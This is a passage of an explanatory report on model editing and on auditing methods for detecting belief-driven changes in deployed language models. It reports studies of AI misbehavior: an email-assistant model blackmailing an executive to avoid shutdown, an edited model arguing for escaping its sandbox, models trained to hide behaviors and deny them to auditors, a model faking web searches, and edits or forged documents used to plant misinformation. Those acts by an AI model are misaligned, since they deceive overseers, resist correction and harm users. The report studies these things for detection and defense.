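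The test that makes ROME look so precise is lenient. A model passes if it prefers the true answer to the inserted one, even if it prefers some third answer to both. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) required the model to give the same answer as before the edit. By that measure, ROME preserved only 41.7 percent of the answers outside the scope of its edits in Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The two experiments used different models and questions, so the stricter test may not explain the whole gap.

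### Why the consequences often don't follow

Editing can also change too little. ROME treats "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" as separate associations, so changing both takes two edits, although a person who learned one would know the other.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) measured this failure using several thousand edits and questions about facts one or two steps from the edited fact. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The researchers counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model had stated the relevant facts correctly before the edit. The table shows the results for ROME on GPT-2 XL.

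| What the edited model should say | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe | 26.5% |
| The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's profession | 37.9% |
| The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Nicholas | 37.7% |
| Prince's mother is the same person as before | 37.6% |

The same edits caused unwanted changes, measured in the last row, and failed to produce changes that should have followed, measured in the other rows. The model lost most of the facts about the subject that it should have kept. Accuracy was much higher, at least 86.8 percent for every model and method, when the question only used another name for the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson.

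When an edit failed to update a consequence, it usually seemed to disrupt the old answer too. In 200 such failures after ROME edits to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model gave the original answer only 20.5 percent of the time. It avoided answering in 45 percent of cases and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest. With the model GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on logical consequences fell from 53.8 percent for randomly chosen subjects to 5.5 percent for popular ones, probably because a model knows more facts that depend on a famous person.

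Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights, by 29 points on average for LLaMA. Synthetic document finetuning also produced much deeper beliefs than direct editing. These models are old, and Cohen and colleagues found that ROME worked better on larger ones, but editing still falls short on newer models. Mao and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B recalled every fact that ROME had inserted, but its accuracy on questions that combined those facts with others rose only from 15.6 to 21.0 percent. Accuracy reached 45.6 percent when the edits described real changes over time instead of invented facts, although those questions also needed fewer steps on average. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) is among the latest attempts to fix this.

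If someone used ROME to edit a tablet's recall into the weights of the pharmacy chain's assistant, the assistant might report the recall correctly but still reorder the tablet. It might also wrongly tell customers that a similar tablet had been recalled.

### What rational revision would require

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that editing has a more basic problem than inaccurate formulas, because researchers haven't settled what an edited model ought to believe. They describe 12 open problems, many of them familiar from philosophical work on how a rational person should revise beliefs.

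Some new facts don't determine what else should change. If a model is edited to say that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so a benchmark that counts only one of these as correct is arbitrary. What should change also depends on the source of the claim. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London will consider who said so, but an editing method typically receives only the sentence and has to treat it as true.

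The right conclusion also depends on background beliefs. If someone has seen every object in the world except one, and every raven so far was black, then learning that the last object is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. For someone with billions of objects left to see, the same apple is almost no evidence. A model's surprising conclusion after an edit might therefore be reasonable given its other beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing research that had checked for this.

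They also doubt that a few steps of training toward a new answer would make a model revise its beliefs rationally, because nothing in its training seems to require this. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and later training rewards truthful answers, as judged by a fixed set of labels. However, models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved reliable, which is some evidence against this view.

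To get a standard that nobody could dispute, Hase and colleagues built a simplified world from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They specified how some facts make others more likely. For example, someone who studied at a particular school of architecture is more likely to be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. If *u* stands for the school a person attended, then after an edit the probability that the person is an architect should be:

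*P*new(architect) = Σ *P*(architect | *u*) · *P*new(*u*), summed over all schools *u*

Suppose that 60 percent of the school's graduates are architects, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. If an edit raises the probability that someone studied there from 5 to 95 percent, the probability that they are an architect should rise from about 5 to about 57 percent. In the experiments, the edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian ones. A small model trained on artificial sentences may not behave like a commercial assistant, but the result does rule out the excuse that the benchmarks had simply chosen debatable answers.

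Most editing experiments also replace a true belief with a false one. Hase and colleagues point out that these experiments provide little evidence of how well editing corrects mistakes, and cite earlier evidence that inserting a falsehood is easier than removing one. A developer who wants to use editing to keep a model accurate needs to remove falsehoods.

### Ten obscure facts and a change in character

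All these tests cover facts closely related to the edited one. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) searched for changes anywhere in a model's behavior. They used ROME to make ten edits to Llama 3 8B, one after another, none with any moral content. One edit changed Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, Albania. Others changed the year a missile entered service and the university linked to a little-known person.

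The edits did well on the usual measures. Accuracy on the edited questions rose from 36 to 98 percent, and rewording the questions made no difference. But accuracy on questions one step away from the edited ones rose only from 57 to 59 percent.

The researchers then gave the original and edited models the same prompts and collected free-text answers of up to 112 tokens. The prompts were statements that express 135 personality traits, opinions and goals; questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions; and unfinished sentences from BOLD, a test of social bias. The researchers sorted the prompts into 200 groups by subject. For each group, GPT-5 read 20 answers from each model and wrote a hypothesis about how the two models differed.

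A language model asked to find a difference will usually find one, so each hypothesis had to pass a blind test. A different model, from the Qwen family, read the hypothesis and one new answer at a time, without knowing which model had written it, and scored from 0 to 100 how well the answer fitted the description of the original model. The researchers summarized 200 such judgments per hypothesis as:

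AUC = Pr(an answer from the original model scores higher than one from the edited model)

Ties count as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the hypothesis doesn't help tell the models apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

Testing 135 hypotheses at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about seven false positives even if the models were identical. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the *M* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *i* at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × *i*/*M*, and accepts every hypothesis up to that rank. This aims to keep false discoveries to an average of 5 percent of the accepted hypotheses. If only one of 135 hypotheses passes, its p-value must be below 0.0004, but if 41 pass, the largest p-value among them can be as high as about 0.015.

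Pope and colleagues applied the same method to two other pairs of models. In one pair, the second model had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. In the other, fine-tuning had made Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Personality statements (135) | BOLD sentences (50) | TruthfulQA questions (15) |
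|---|---|---|---|
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

A conventional test would have missed nearly all of this in the edited model. The probability of answering yes or no to the personality statements shifted by only 0.015 on average between the two models. The size of this shift was also almost unrelated to how well a hypothesis distinguished the two models' written answers.

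GPT-5 then summarized the hypotheses that had passed. The edited model often turned an ordinary question into a psychological assessment, with rating scales and diagnoses. It digressed into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. It was also more likely to justify harm and deception, and to endorse dominance and the pursuit of maximum utility. When asked about an AI's wish to escape its sandbox, the isolated environment where developers test it, the original model tended to discuss sandboxes as a safety tool. The edited model more often described imprisonment and argued for escape.

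#### How strong is the evidence on harm?

The evidence that the model changed is strong, but the evidence about its ethics is much weaker. The hypothesis that the edited model recast entertainers as political figures had an AUC of 0.877. The hypotheses about escaping a sandbox and about treating deception and broken promises as a means to good ends had AUCs of 0.584 and 0.583. Both scores are close to the lowest that passed, and the sandbox hypothesis did no better than chance on prompts about other subjects.

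Each hypothesis also combines several differences. The deception hypothesis mentions religious and psychological language too, and the blind judge may have relied on that language to recognize the edited model. Pope and colleagues warn that a hypothesis can pass the test even if some of its clauses are inaccurate, and they didn't test the summary's themes separately.

The number of hypotheses that passed also depended on the judge. With a Gemini model in place of Qwen, the average per collection fell from 29.3 to 14. In a separate run with the Gemini judge and the default settings, only 9 of the 135 hypotheses about personality statements passed. However, all the judges agreed on the order of the three changes. To test the method on known targets, the researchers prompted a model to adopt one of 36 personas, and at least one hypothesis identified the persona in every run.

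The Harry Potter result shows that the procedure doesn't report differences for every altered model. None of the 135 hypotheses about personality passed, even though the judge had a better chance of finding small differences there. It made 400 judgments per hypothesis, twice as many as for the edited model. On BOLD's sentences, the altered model left more blanks and gave vaguer and less accurate answers. None of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter, so the damage to its factual knowledge had spread beyond the books. The two experiments used different models and methods, so they don't establish that editing is generally riskier than unlearning.

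#### A new belief, or a damaged model?

Abel Seyler's death in Tirana gives the model no reason to find deception more justifiable. So the change in the model's conduct after the ten edits doesn't seem to come from what the new facts say, though at first it looks like new beliefs changing behavior in a way that a value audit would miss.

The model's other new habits suggest spillover and damage. Two of the ten edits had Tirana and Tajikistan as their new answers, and the model brought up Albania and the former Soviet republics when discussing actors and sports awards. ROME's formula predicts something like this, because each edit also pushes other keys toward the same new value. Pope and colleagues suggest that the rating scales came from the question format they used for the edits. The edited model also repeated itself, contradicted itself and changed the subject much more often than the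 original, which already had some of these faults.

The ethical change probably has a similar cause, but this experiment can't confirm it. One control would be to state the same ten facts in the original model's prompt. If the model then justified harm more often, the facts would be responsible. Another would be to make ten edits with unrelated answers, such as the names of flowers. If the model stopped discussing Albania but still justified harm, that would suggest general damage from editing. Pope and colleagues report neither comparison. Until someone runs both, the result is better evidence that a yes-or-no audit can miss a change than that false beliefs caused the change.

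### Edits aimed at conduct

In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) edited moral conduct on purpose by adapting the method used for facts. A factual edit keeps a subject and a relation and replaces the answer. In their version, the editor either keeps a scenario and replaces what the agent does in it, or keeps an action and replaces the moral judgment of it. They made these edits with ROME, with a restricted form of fine-tuning, and with instructions in the prompt.

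They found that edits could steer an agent toward kind or malicious behavior in a chosen scenario, and could also shift its moral choices across many other scenarios. This wider shift conflicts with their own definition of a successful edit, which requires the model to behave as before on every input outside the edited set. An attacker might welcome the wider shift, but a developer who wanted to correct one bad behavior would have to test for it.

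These edits differ from giving a model a new belief about the world. Changing the model's judgment that an action is wrong changes one of its values directly, so an audit of its values has a fair chance of detecting the change. Changing only its response to one scenario might change neither its beliefs nor its values, just as a person can memorize a line without meaning it.

The same doubt applies to *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026), which provides more than 1,200 edits to moral judgments. One edit replaces "dishonesty" with "creativity" as what cheating on an exam illustrates. Another replaces "biodiversity" with "tourism" as what funding wildlife conservation protects. The main measure of success is whether the new word becomes the model's most likely next word. But conservation can protect both biodiversity and tourism, and a model that calls cheating creative may still advise a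 student against it. The experiments also mainly used GPT-2 XL, which is too old and too small to reveal much about how a current assistant would act.

Mao and colleagues tested editing as an attack, using it to plant misinformation, social bias and unsafe responses. Five ROME edits carrying misinformation changed Llama 3 8B's scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.3 percentage points, so a company that ran only such tests would have seen nothing wrong. A classifier trained on examples of ROME's edits could recognize them with high accuracy, but such classifiers worked poorly on editing methods they hadn't seen.

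### Would anyone edit a deployed model this way?

Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store knowledge, and they state that it is "not intended as a practical method for large-scale model training". ROME changes one fact at a time, though a later method, MEMIT, can change many at once. Every experiment described here used a research copy of a model, and most of those models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The experiments show what editing can do to such a model, but not how many commercial products contain edited weights.

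A business that wants a model to use a new fact can put it in the context more easily than it can edit the weights. Editing is more attractive to someone who wants a change to go unnoticed, because it barely changes ordinary test scores. That person could edit an open-weight model and publish it as a harmless copy, and a company that built on the copy would inherit the edit.

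## How can a belief-driven change be detected?

The possible tests depend on the tester's access to the model. A customer who rents a model over the internet can usually only send it text and read its answers. The business that runs a product can also log the context the model received for each answer. Only the developer, or someone with a copy of an open-weight model, can examine the weights and the activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text).

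### Testing with outputs alone

To find out whether a document changes a model's behavior, a tester can run the same tasks with and without it. Suppose the payment agent's folder now contains a notice that the finance department has verified a supplier. The tester gives the agent forged invoices from that supplier, once with the notice in its context and once with an unrelated notice of the same length, and counts how often it pays. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates:

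effect = *r*(document present) − *r*(document absent)

The unrelated notice is needed because any extra text can change a model's answers. The tester should also try a document that makes the opposite claim, such as a notice that the supplier failed verification. If payments rise with the original document and fall with the opposite one, the agent is responding to the claim. If both documents change payments in the same direction, the agent may only be responding to the mention of the supplier. Højmark and colleagues applied the same idea to a model's weights by training copies of the model on opposing beliefs.

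Harmful actions are usually rare, so these tests need many runs. Suppose the agent pays 2 percent of forged invoices without the notice and 4 percent with it. The number of runs needed in each condition is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets a two-sided significance level of 5 percent, which is the chance of a false positive when there is no real difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs per condition. Even with that many runs, a measured difference of 2 percentage points would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.6 to 3.4 points.

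Detecting a rise from 20 to 40 percent would take only about 80 runs per condition, but detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would take about 23,500. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Showing the agent one forged invoice 1,140 times would mostly measure its response to that invoice. It is better to use many different invoices and show each one in both conditions, so that an unusually obvious forgery doesn't distort the comparison.

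An experiment by Sutradhar and Roger had too few runs to establish whether an added fact changed the model's behavior. The model played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. With no added fact, the model used the affair to pressure the executive in 13 of 120 runs (10.8 percent). When the user's message also stated that the scenario was a real deployment, it did so in 20 of 120 (16.7 percent). The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 15. They would have needed about 540 runs per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one observed.

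The same experiment shows why both conditions must use the same model. Sutradhar and Roger had trained this model, a version of Qwen3.6-27B, to accept facts supplied in its prompt. The untrained version blackmailed in 121 of 240 runs and the trained one in 33 of 240. Someone who compared the untrained model without the fact to the trained model with it would have wrongly concluded that the fact made blackmail much rarer, when the training was responsible.

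#### Why factual questions need action tasks

A model's actions can change for reasons other than a new belief, so the tester should pair each action task with factual questions and keep their wording the same across tests. For example, the tester might ask the payment agent whether finance has verified the supplier. This should be done in a separate run, because asking before the task could remind the agent of the notice.

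If a model's answers to factual questions and its actions both change, a new belief is a plausible explanation. If only the answers change, the model has learned the claim but isn't acting on it, which is common after synthetic document finetuning. An auditor who asked only factual questions would overestimate the danger here. If only the actions change, the cause could be an instruction, a changed value, damage to the model, or a belief that the questions didn't cover. The auditor also has to repeat the questions and tasks with nothing changed, since an inconsistent model will sometimes change its answers or actions anyway.

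Fixed questions cover only facts someone thought to ask about. Pope and colleagues' blind comparison of free-text answers covers a wider range, but it requires access to both versions of the model.

### Using a log of the context

A paired test needs a suspect document, which the operator can find in a log of the agent's context. If the payment agent has paid a forged invoice, the operator can replay that session many times, with and without each retrieved document, stored memory or tool result. If the agent stops paying the invoice when an item is removed, that item contributed to the mistake. The log has to contain the text of each item, not just a link, because a web page may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

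Removing one item at a time can miss a claim that several documents support together, as in the attack that Pereira and colleagues tested. The operator can instead restore the whole folder to last week's version. If the old behavior returns, the operator can put back half of the new documents to see which half causes the change, then keep halving the group that does. If one document is responsible, finding it among 1,000 takes about 10 comparisons. If several have to appear together, the search is harder, because splitting them up may make the effect disappear.

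#### Replaying production conversations

Logs also let developers test a new model on realistic inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of doing this that was tested at OpenAI. The researchers sampled conversations from a released model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a candidate model write the next reply. An automated audit looked for new kinds of misbehavior in these replies, and graders estimated how often known kinds occurred. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic to check their forecasts.

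The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the production results. Their forecasts for three earlier models were retrospective.

When the real rate of a misbehavior had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7. The method was less impressive when rates had changed little. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it was with the previous model did about as well overall.

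The replay can also reveal unfamiliar behavior. GPT-5.1 repeatedly used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. An audit of the replayed conversations would have found this before release. But the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay environment and the real product, not to changes in what users asked.

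Models also rarely take replayed conversations for tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.1 percent of the replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 5.4 percent of real traffic and at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests. A replay is therefore less likely to measure behavior that appears only when a model believes someone is testing it.

#### Why a replay misses later facts

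Deployment simulation replays earlier conversations, unchanged, with a new model. It can detect a belief that came with the new weights if ordinary users raise the subject and a grader or audit recognizes the result as misbehavior. It cannot cover facts that arrive after the replayed period, because the conversations contain only what people had written and systems had retrieved by then. For example, no replayed conversation will mention a drug recall that happens next month. A replay with live web search could bring in newer pages, but only pages that exist on the day of the test.

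Williams and colleagues list world events and new third-party tools among the things that could make a forecast wrong. Their main data did not include conversations with file attachments, or traffic from businesses and from programs that call the model directly. Those are some of the settings where a model is most likely to act on unchecked documents. An operator could insert a new document into replayed conversations and compare the results with the originals. This would be a paired test with realistic inputs, but the operator would still have to know which document to insert.

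Agent sessions are harder to replay because their tool calls depend on files and services that have since changed. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model simulated the tool results. A judge that saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session at first mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code from that date, past tool results and read-only network services.

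Replays can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would appear in only about one in ten replays of a million conversations. Outside testers have to rely on older public data, too. Forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

The production data are also a reason to keep measuring after release. For the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more within one deployment than between successive models. A single measurement at release would have missed this variation. The variation isn't evidence that new facts caused it, since updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of it.

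### Reading the model's internal activity

A truth probe is a linear probe trained on statements known to be true or false. The tester records the model's activations at the end of each statement as a vector *h*. Training then finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate the true statements from the false ones in this formula:

*P*(true) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

The probe is called linear because it uses only a weighted sum of the activations, which is often enough to distinguish true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear classifier separated true statements from altered ones with over 95 percent accuracy in all the middle and late layers of Llama 3 8B.

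A probe measures how a model represents a claim, not whether the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents to implant false claims, and a probe labeled most of those claims true. An auditor relying on the probe would usually have concluded that the models were well informed.

The stricter probe did better, but it had to be trained on other implanted falsehoods, which an auditor who doesn't know what a model has learned wouldn't have. It also seems to have detected more than falsehood, since some of its components responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed.

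Probes may be more useful for comparing a model before and after a change, but training can alter how the model represents truth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using models that took on the views of historical figures such as Darwin and models with emergent misalignment. In one misaligned version of Llama 3.3 70B, they found that the direction separating true from false statements had turned by about 55 degrees. They therefore trained a new probe for each altered model and rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

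| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in the probe's score for false claims | Defends the claims when challenged | Uses the claims in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Longer training on the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows cover claims that people believed in the character's day, such as the existence of an ether that carries light. The last row covers different claims, and its probe score comes from falsehoods about historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable to the other two. Still, the probe and the behavioral tests clearly measure different things. The model with longer character training defended its claims about as often as the misaligned one, but its probe score rose less than half as much.

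The two groups also disagree about how much prompts affect a probe's scores. Sturgeon and colleagues found that telling a model to play a historical figure changed what it said but had little effect on the scores. Slocum and colleagues found that persuasive prompts often made a probe label false claims as true. The most likely reason is that persuasive prompts argue that a claim is correct, while role-play prompts assign a role, though neither group compared the two directly. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that probes may respond to something related to belief rather than belief itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

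#### The Jacobian lens

A truth probe is used to answer one question chosen in advance, while the Jacobian lens translates a model's activations into a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the lens as a way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may not have mentioned.

For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activations *h* at one token would affect the final layer's activations at that token and every later one. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts, to separate the model's general tendencies from the details of any one text:

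*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*ℓ · *h*))

The first line gives a matrix that converts the layer's activations into the form the final layer uses. In the second line, norm rescales the result, *W* is the matrix the model normally uses to score each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are the ones the activations tend to make the model say, now or later. In one example, the lens showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognized suspicious search results as a prompt injection.

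Sutradhar and Roger used this tool to look for signs that a model registers a claim as false. The table shows the average number of terms such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten words across the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, just after the model had read a fact in its prompt.

| Model and fact | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Original model, false fact | 0.534 |
| Original model, true fact | 0.007 |
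| Model trained on documents about this false fact | 0.006 |
| Model trained on documents about a different false fact | 0.324 |

The lens is useful for facts supplied in a prompt because a high reading suggests that the model is responding as if a claim were true without believing it. But a falsehood trained into the weights gave almost the same reading as a true fact. The lens can detect a model's doubts about a claim, so it doesn't help when the model fully believes a false one.

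Fine-tuning might also have made the lens inaccurate, so the researchers fitted a new one to each trained model and got the same results. In another, less reassuring check, they put plainly false statements in an ordinary part of the system prompt, outside the labeled field that they had trained some models to trust. The original model's reading was 1.74, while the trained models' were between 0.31 and 0.34. A low reading could therefore mean that a model reacts less to falsehoods in general, rather than that it believes the statement being tested. A tester can check for this by taking the same reading for statements that the model surely knows are false.

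The lens readings were also poor predictors of how often the model would defend individual facts. In the model that had learned to trust the labeled field from documents alone, the signs of doubt the lens showed for a fact were almost unrelated to how often the model still defended that fact after two challenges (a correlation of 0.03). After further training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt, the correlation was −0.37, so the model defended facts with more signs of doubt somewhat less often.

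The standard lens produces single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such tools, adds that the lens's readings become uninformative in the last layers, where they mostly repeat the model's output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that earlier demonstrations on misbehaving models used prompts that triggered the misbehavior. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may find no sign of the misbehavior in the lens's readings.

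It isn't clear how much better the Jacobian lens is than simpler tools. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 29 wrong answers by Minerva, a 7-billion-parameter model. The Jacobian lens found signs of the correct answer in 25 of them. The logit lens, which decodes activations without correcting for the layers that follow, found signs in 21, and a linear probe on the same layers found signs in 14. But the difference between the two lenses could be due to chance, and a probe on a better-chosen layer found signs in 18, which was not significantly fewer than the Jacobian lens's 25.

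### Searching the weights for an unknown change

Probes and lenses are easiest to use when the auditor already has a claim in mind. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) tested how well an automated investigator could find a change without knowing what to look for. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of faking solutions to impossible coding problems.

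Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations, and the other half learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which the model, called PRISM-4, behaved that way. The second group is the closest example of a belief-driven change, because its training consisted of claims about the model itself. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method trained the model to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalized confessions.

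The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questioned each model in 16 runs per set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools given to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus forced openings for the model's answers, with prompts written by a helper model | 51.6% |
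| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

Success depended heavily on how the hidden behavior was trained into the model. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on document-trained models that had the milder training against confession, and in 22.2 percent of runs on conversation-trained models that had the stronger training. Giving models raw text to continue worked especially well on the document-trained models, with success rates above 80 percent, probably because it resembled their training.

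Tools that read or change a model's activations require access to its weights. They raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training against confession.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that an investigator often failed even when a tool provided good evidence. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text tool without a helper model to write the prompts, the investigator never used it. When it had Petri's summaries to read, it questioned the model under investigation about a third as often. Changes meant to make models honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. In one case, a tool pointed directly to the format of programming-contest problems, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the faked solutions. A more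 capable investigator might avoid some of these mistakes.

Even the best result probably overstates how well an auditor would do with a deployed model. A run could count as successful with nine wrong guesses, and a real auditor wouldn't know which guess was right. The researchers also gave each model a distinct behavior through concentrated training. A single new fact about one supplier would leave much less to find, and the model might behave normally until it received an invoice from that supplier.

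#### Asking the model what changed

Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to ask the model how its training changed it. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues tested this in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), using changes that may have been unintended. They collected 213 fine-tuned versions of two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They gave each version 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as malware and fraud, and scored its compliance from 1 to 5. They measured the shift in each category as the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original model's.

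The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own shift. At each layer, the adapter receives separate inputs from the original weights and the fine-tuning, so it can distinguish what is new. They tested it on models it hadn't seen, covering both categories from its training and new ones. The table shows how often each method correctly reported that a model had become safer, become riskier or stayed about the same.

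| Model and categories | Asking without an adapter | Always giving the most common training answer | Classifier reading the activations | Model with the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, familiar categories | 12.9% | 64.6% | 66.4% | 72.6% |
| Gemma, familiar categories | 29.4% | 53.7% | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| Qwen, new categories | 22.3% | 48.4% | 45.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemma, new categories | 31.8% | 51.0% | 47.1% | 51.9% |

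Just asking a model was less accurate than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The adapter was much more accurate, but only modestly better than always giving the same answer. For Gemma in new categories, it had almost no advantage over doing that, and it scored 26.3 on a measure that weights all three answers equally, below the 31.3 expected from random guessing. This suggests it relied heavily on the most common answer.

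Unlike a classifier, the adapter can also describe the change, and its descriptions were clearly better than those from models without an adapter. But Yoshida and colleagues trained it to report changes in compliance with harmful requests. If the pharmacy chain fine-tuned its assistant on a forged recall notice, the assistant might refuse harmful requests exactly as before. The adapter would then be correct to report no change in any of the 13 categories, even though the assistant was giving customers bad advice about the tablet.

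### What each method would miss

The gaps differ according to how a fact reached the model.

| Method | Text in the context | Further training | Direct edit to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired runs | Rare actions in small samples; claims spread over several documents, if the tester removes only one | Any effect of the training, unless the tester has a matching copy without it | Any effect of the edit, unless the tester has an unedited copy |
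| Factual questions with action tasks | Facts nobody asks about; documents the system doesn't retrieve during the test | Facts nobody asks about | Side effects on unrelated subjects |
| Deployment simulation | Documents that arrive after the replayed period | Rare failures; beliefs that the sampled conversations don't bring up | The same gaps as for further training |
| Truth probe | Falsehoods in a persuasive prompt, which it may label true | Deeply implanted falsehoods, which it may label true | Edits that change an answer but not how the model represents the claim |
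| Jacobian lens | False claims the model accepts without doubt | Trained-in falsehoods, which can look the same as true facts | Unknown; Sutradhar and Roger didn't test edits |
| Automated investigator | Documents that aren't in the context during the audit | Most behaviors learned from conversations, after strong training against confession | Unknown; AuditBench contains no edited models |
| Trained self-report | All of it, because the weights haven't changed | Changes in belief that don't affect compliance with harmful requests | Unknown; Yoshida and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models |

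## When should a deployed system be tested again, and what limits the harm?

Tests cannot cover every fact a deployed system will encounter, so its operator has to decide which new information the system should act on and when to test the system again. The pharmacy assistant has to accept some new information, or it would keep recommending recalled tablets. But if it accepted everything, anyone who got a forged notice into its folder could take a safe tablet off sale.

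### When is a change of mind warranted?

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In terms of odds:

odds after *E* = odds before *E* · *P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | not *H*)

Here *H* is the claim and *E* is the new evidence. The payment agent gave odds of 9 to 1 that an invoice was genuine, then 49 to 1 after it read that the finance department had verified the supplier. That change is justified only if genuine suppliers are about 5.4 times as likely as fraudulent ones to have such a notice. Suppose 90 percent of genuine suppliers have one, but so do half of fraudulent suppliers, because notices are easy to forge. The ratio is then 1.8, so the chance of fraud falls from 10 percent to 5.8 percent rather than 2 percent, and the agent should still hold the invoice.

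A message saying that a director wants the invoice paid today should hardly change the estimate, because fraudsters send such messages too. A revision is warranted if the new information bears on the claim, its source is reliable enough to justify a change of that size, and the revision would reverse if the information turned out to be false. A change that fails any of these conditions is unwarranted drift.

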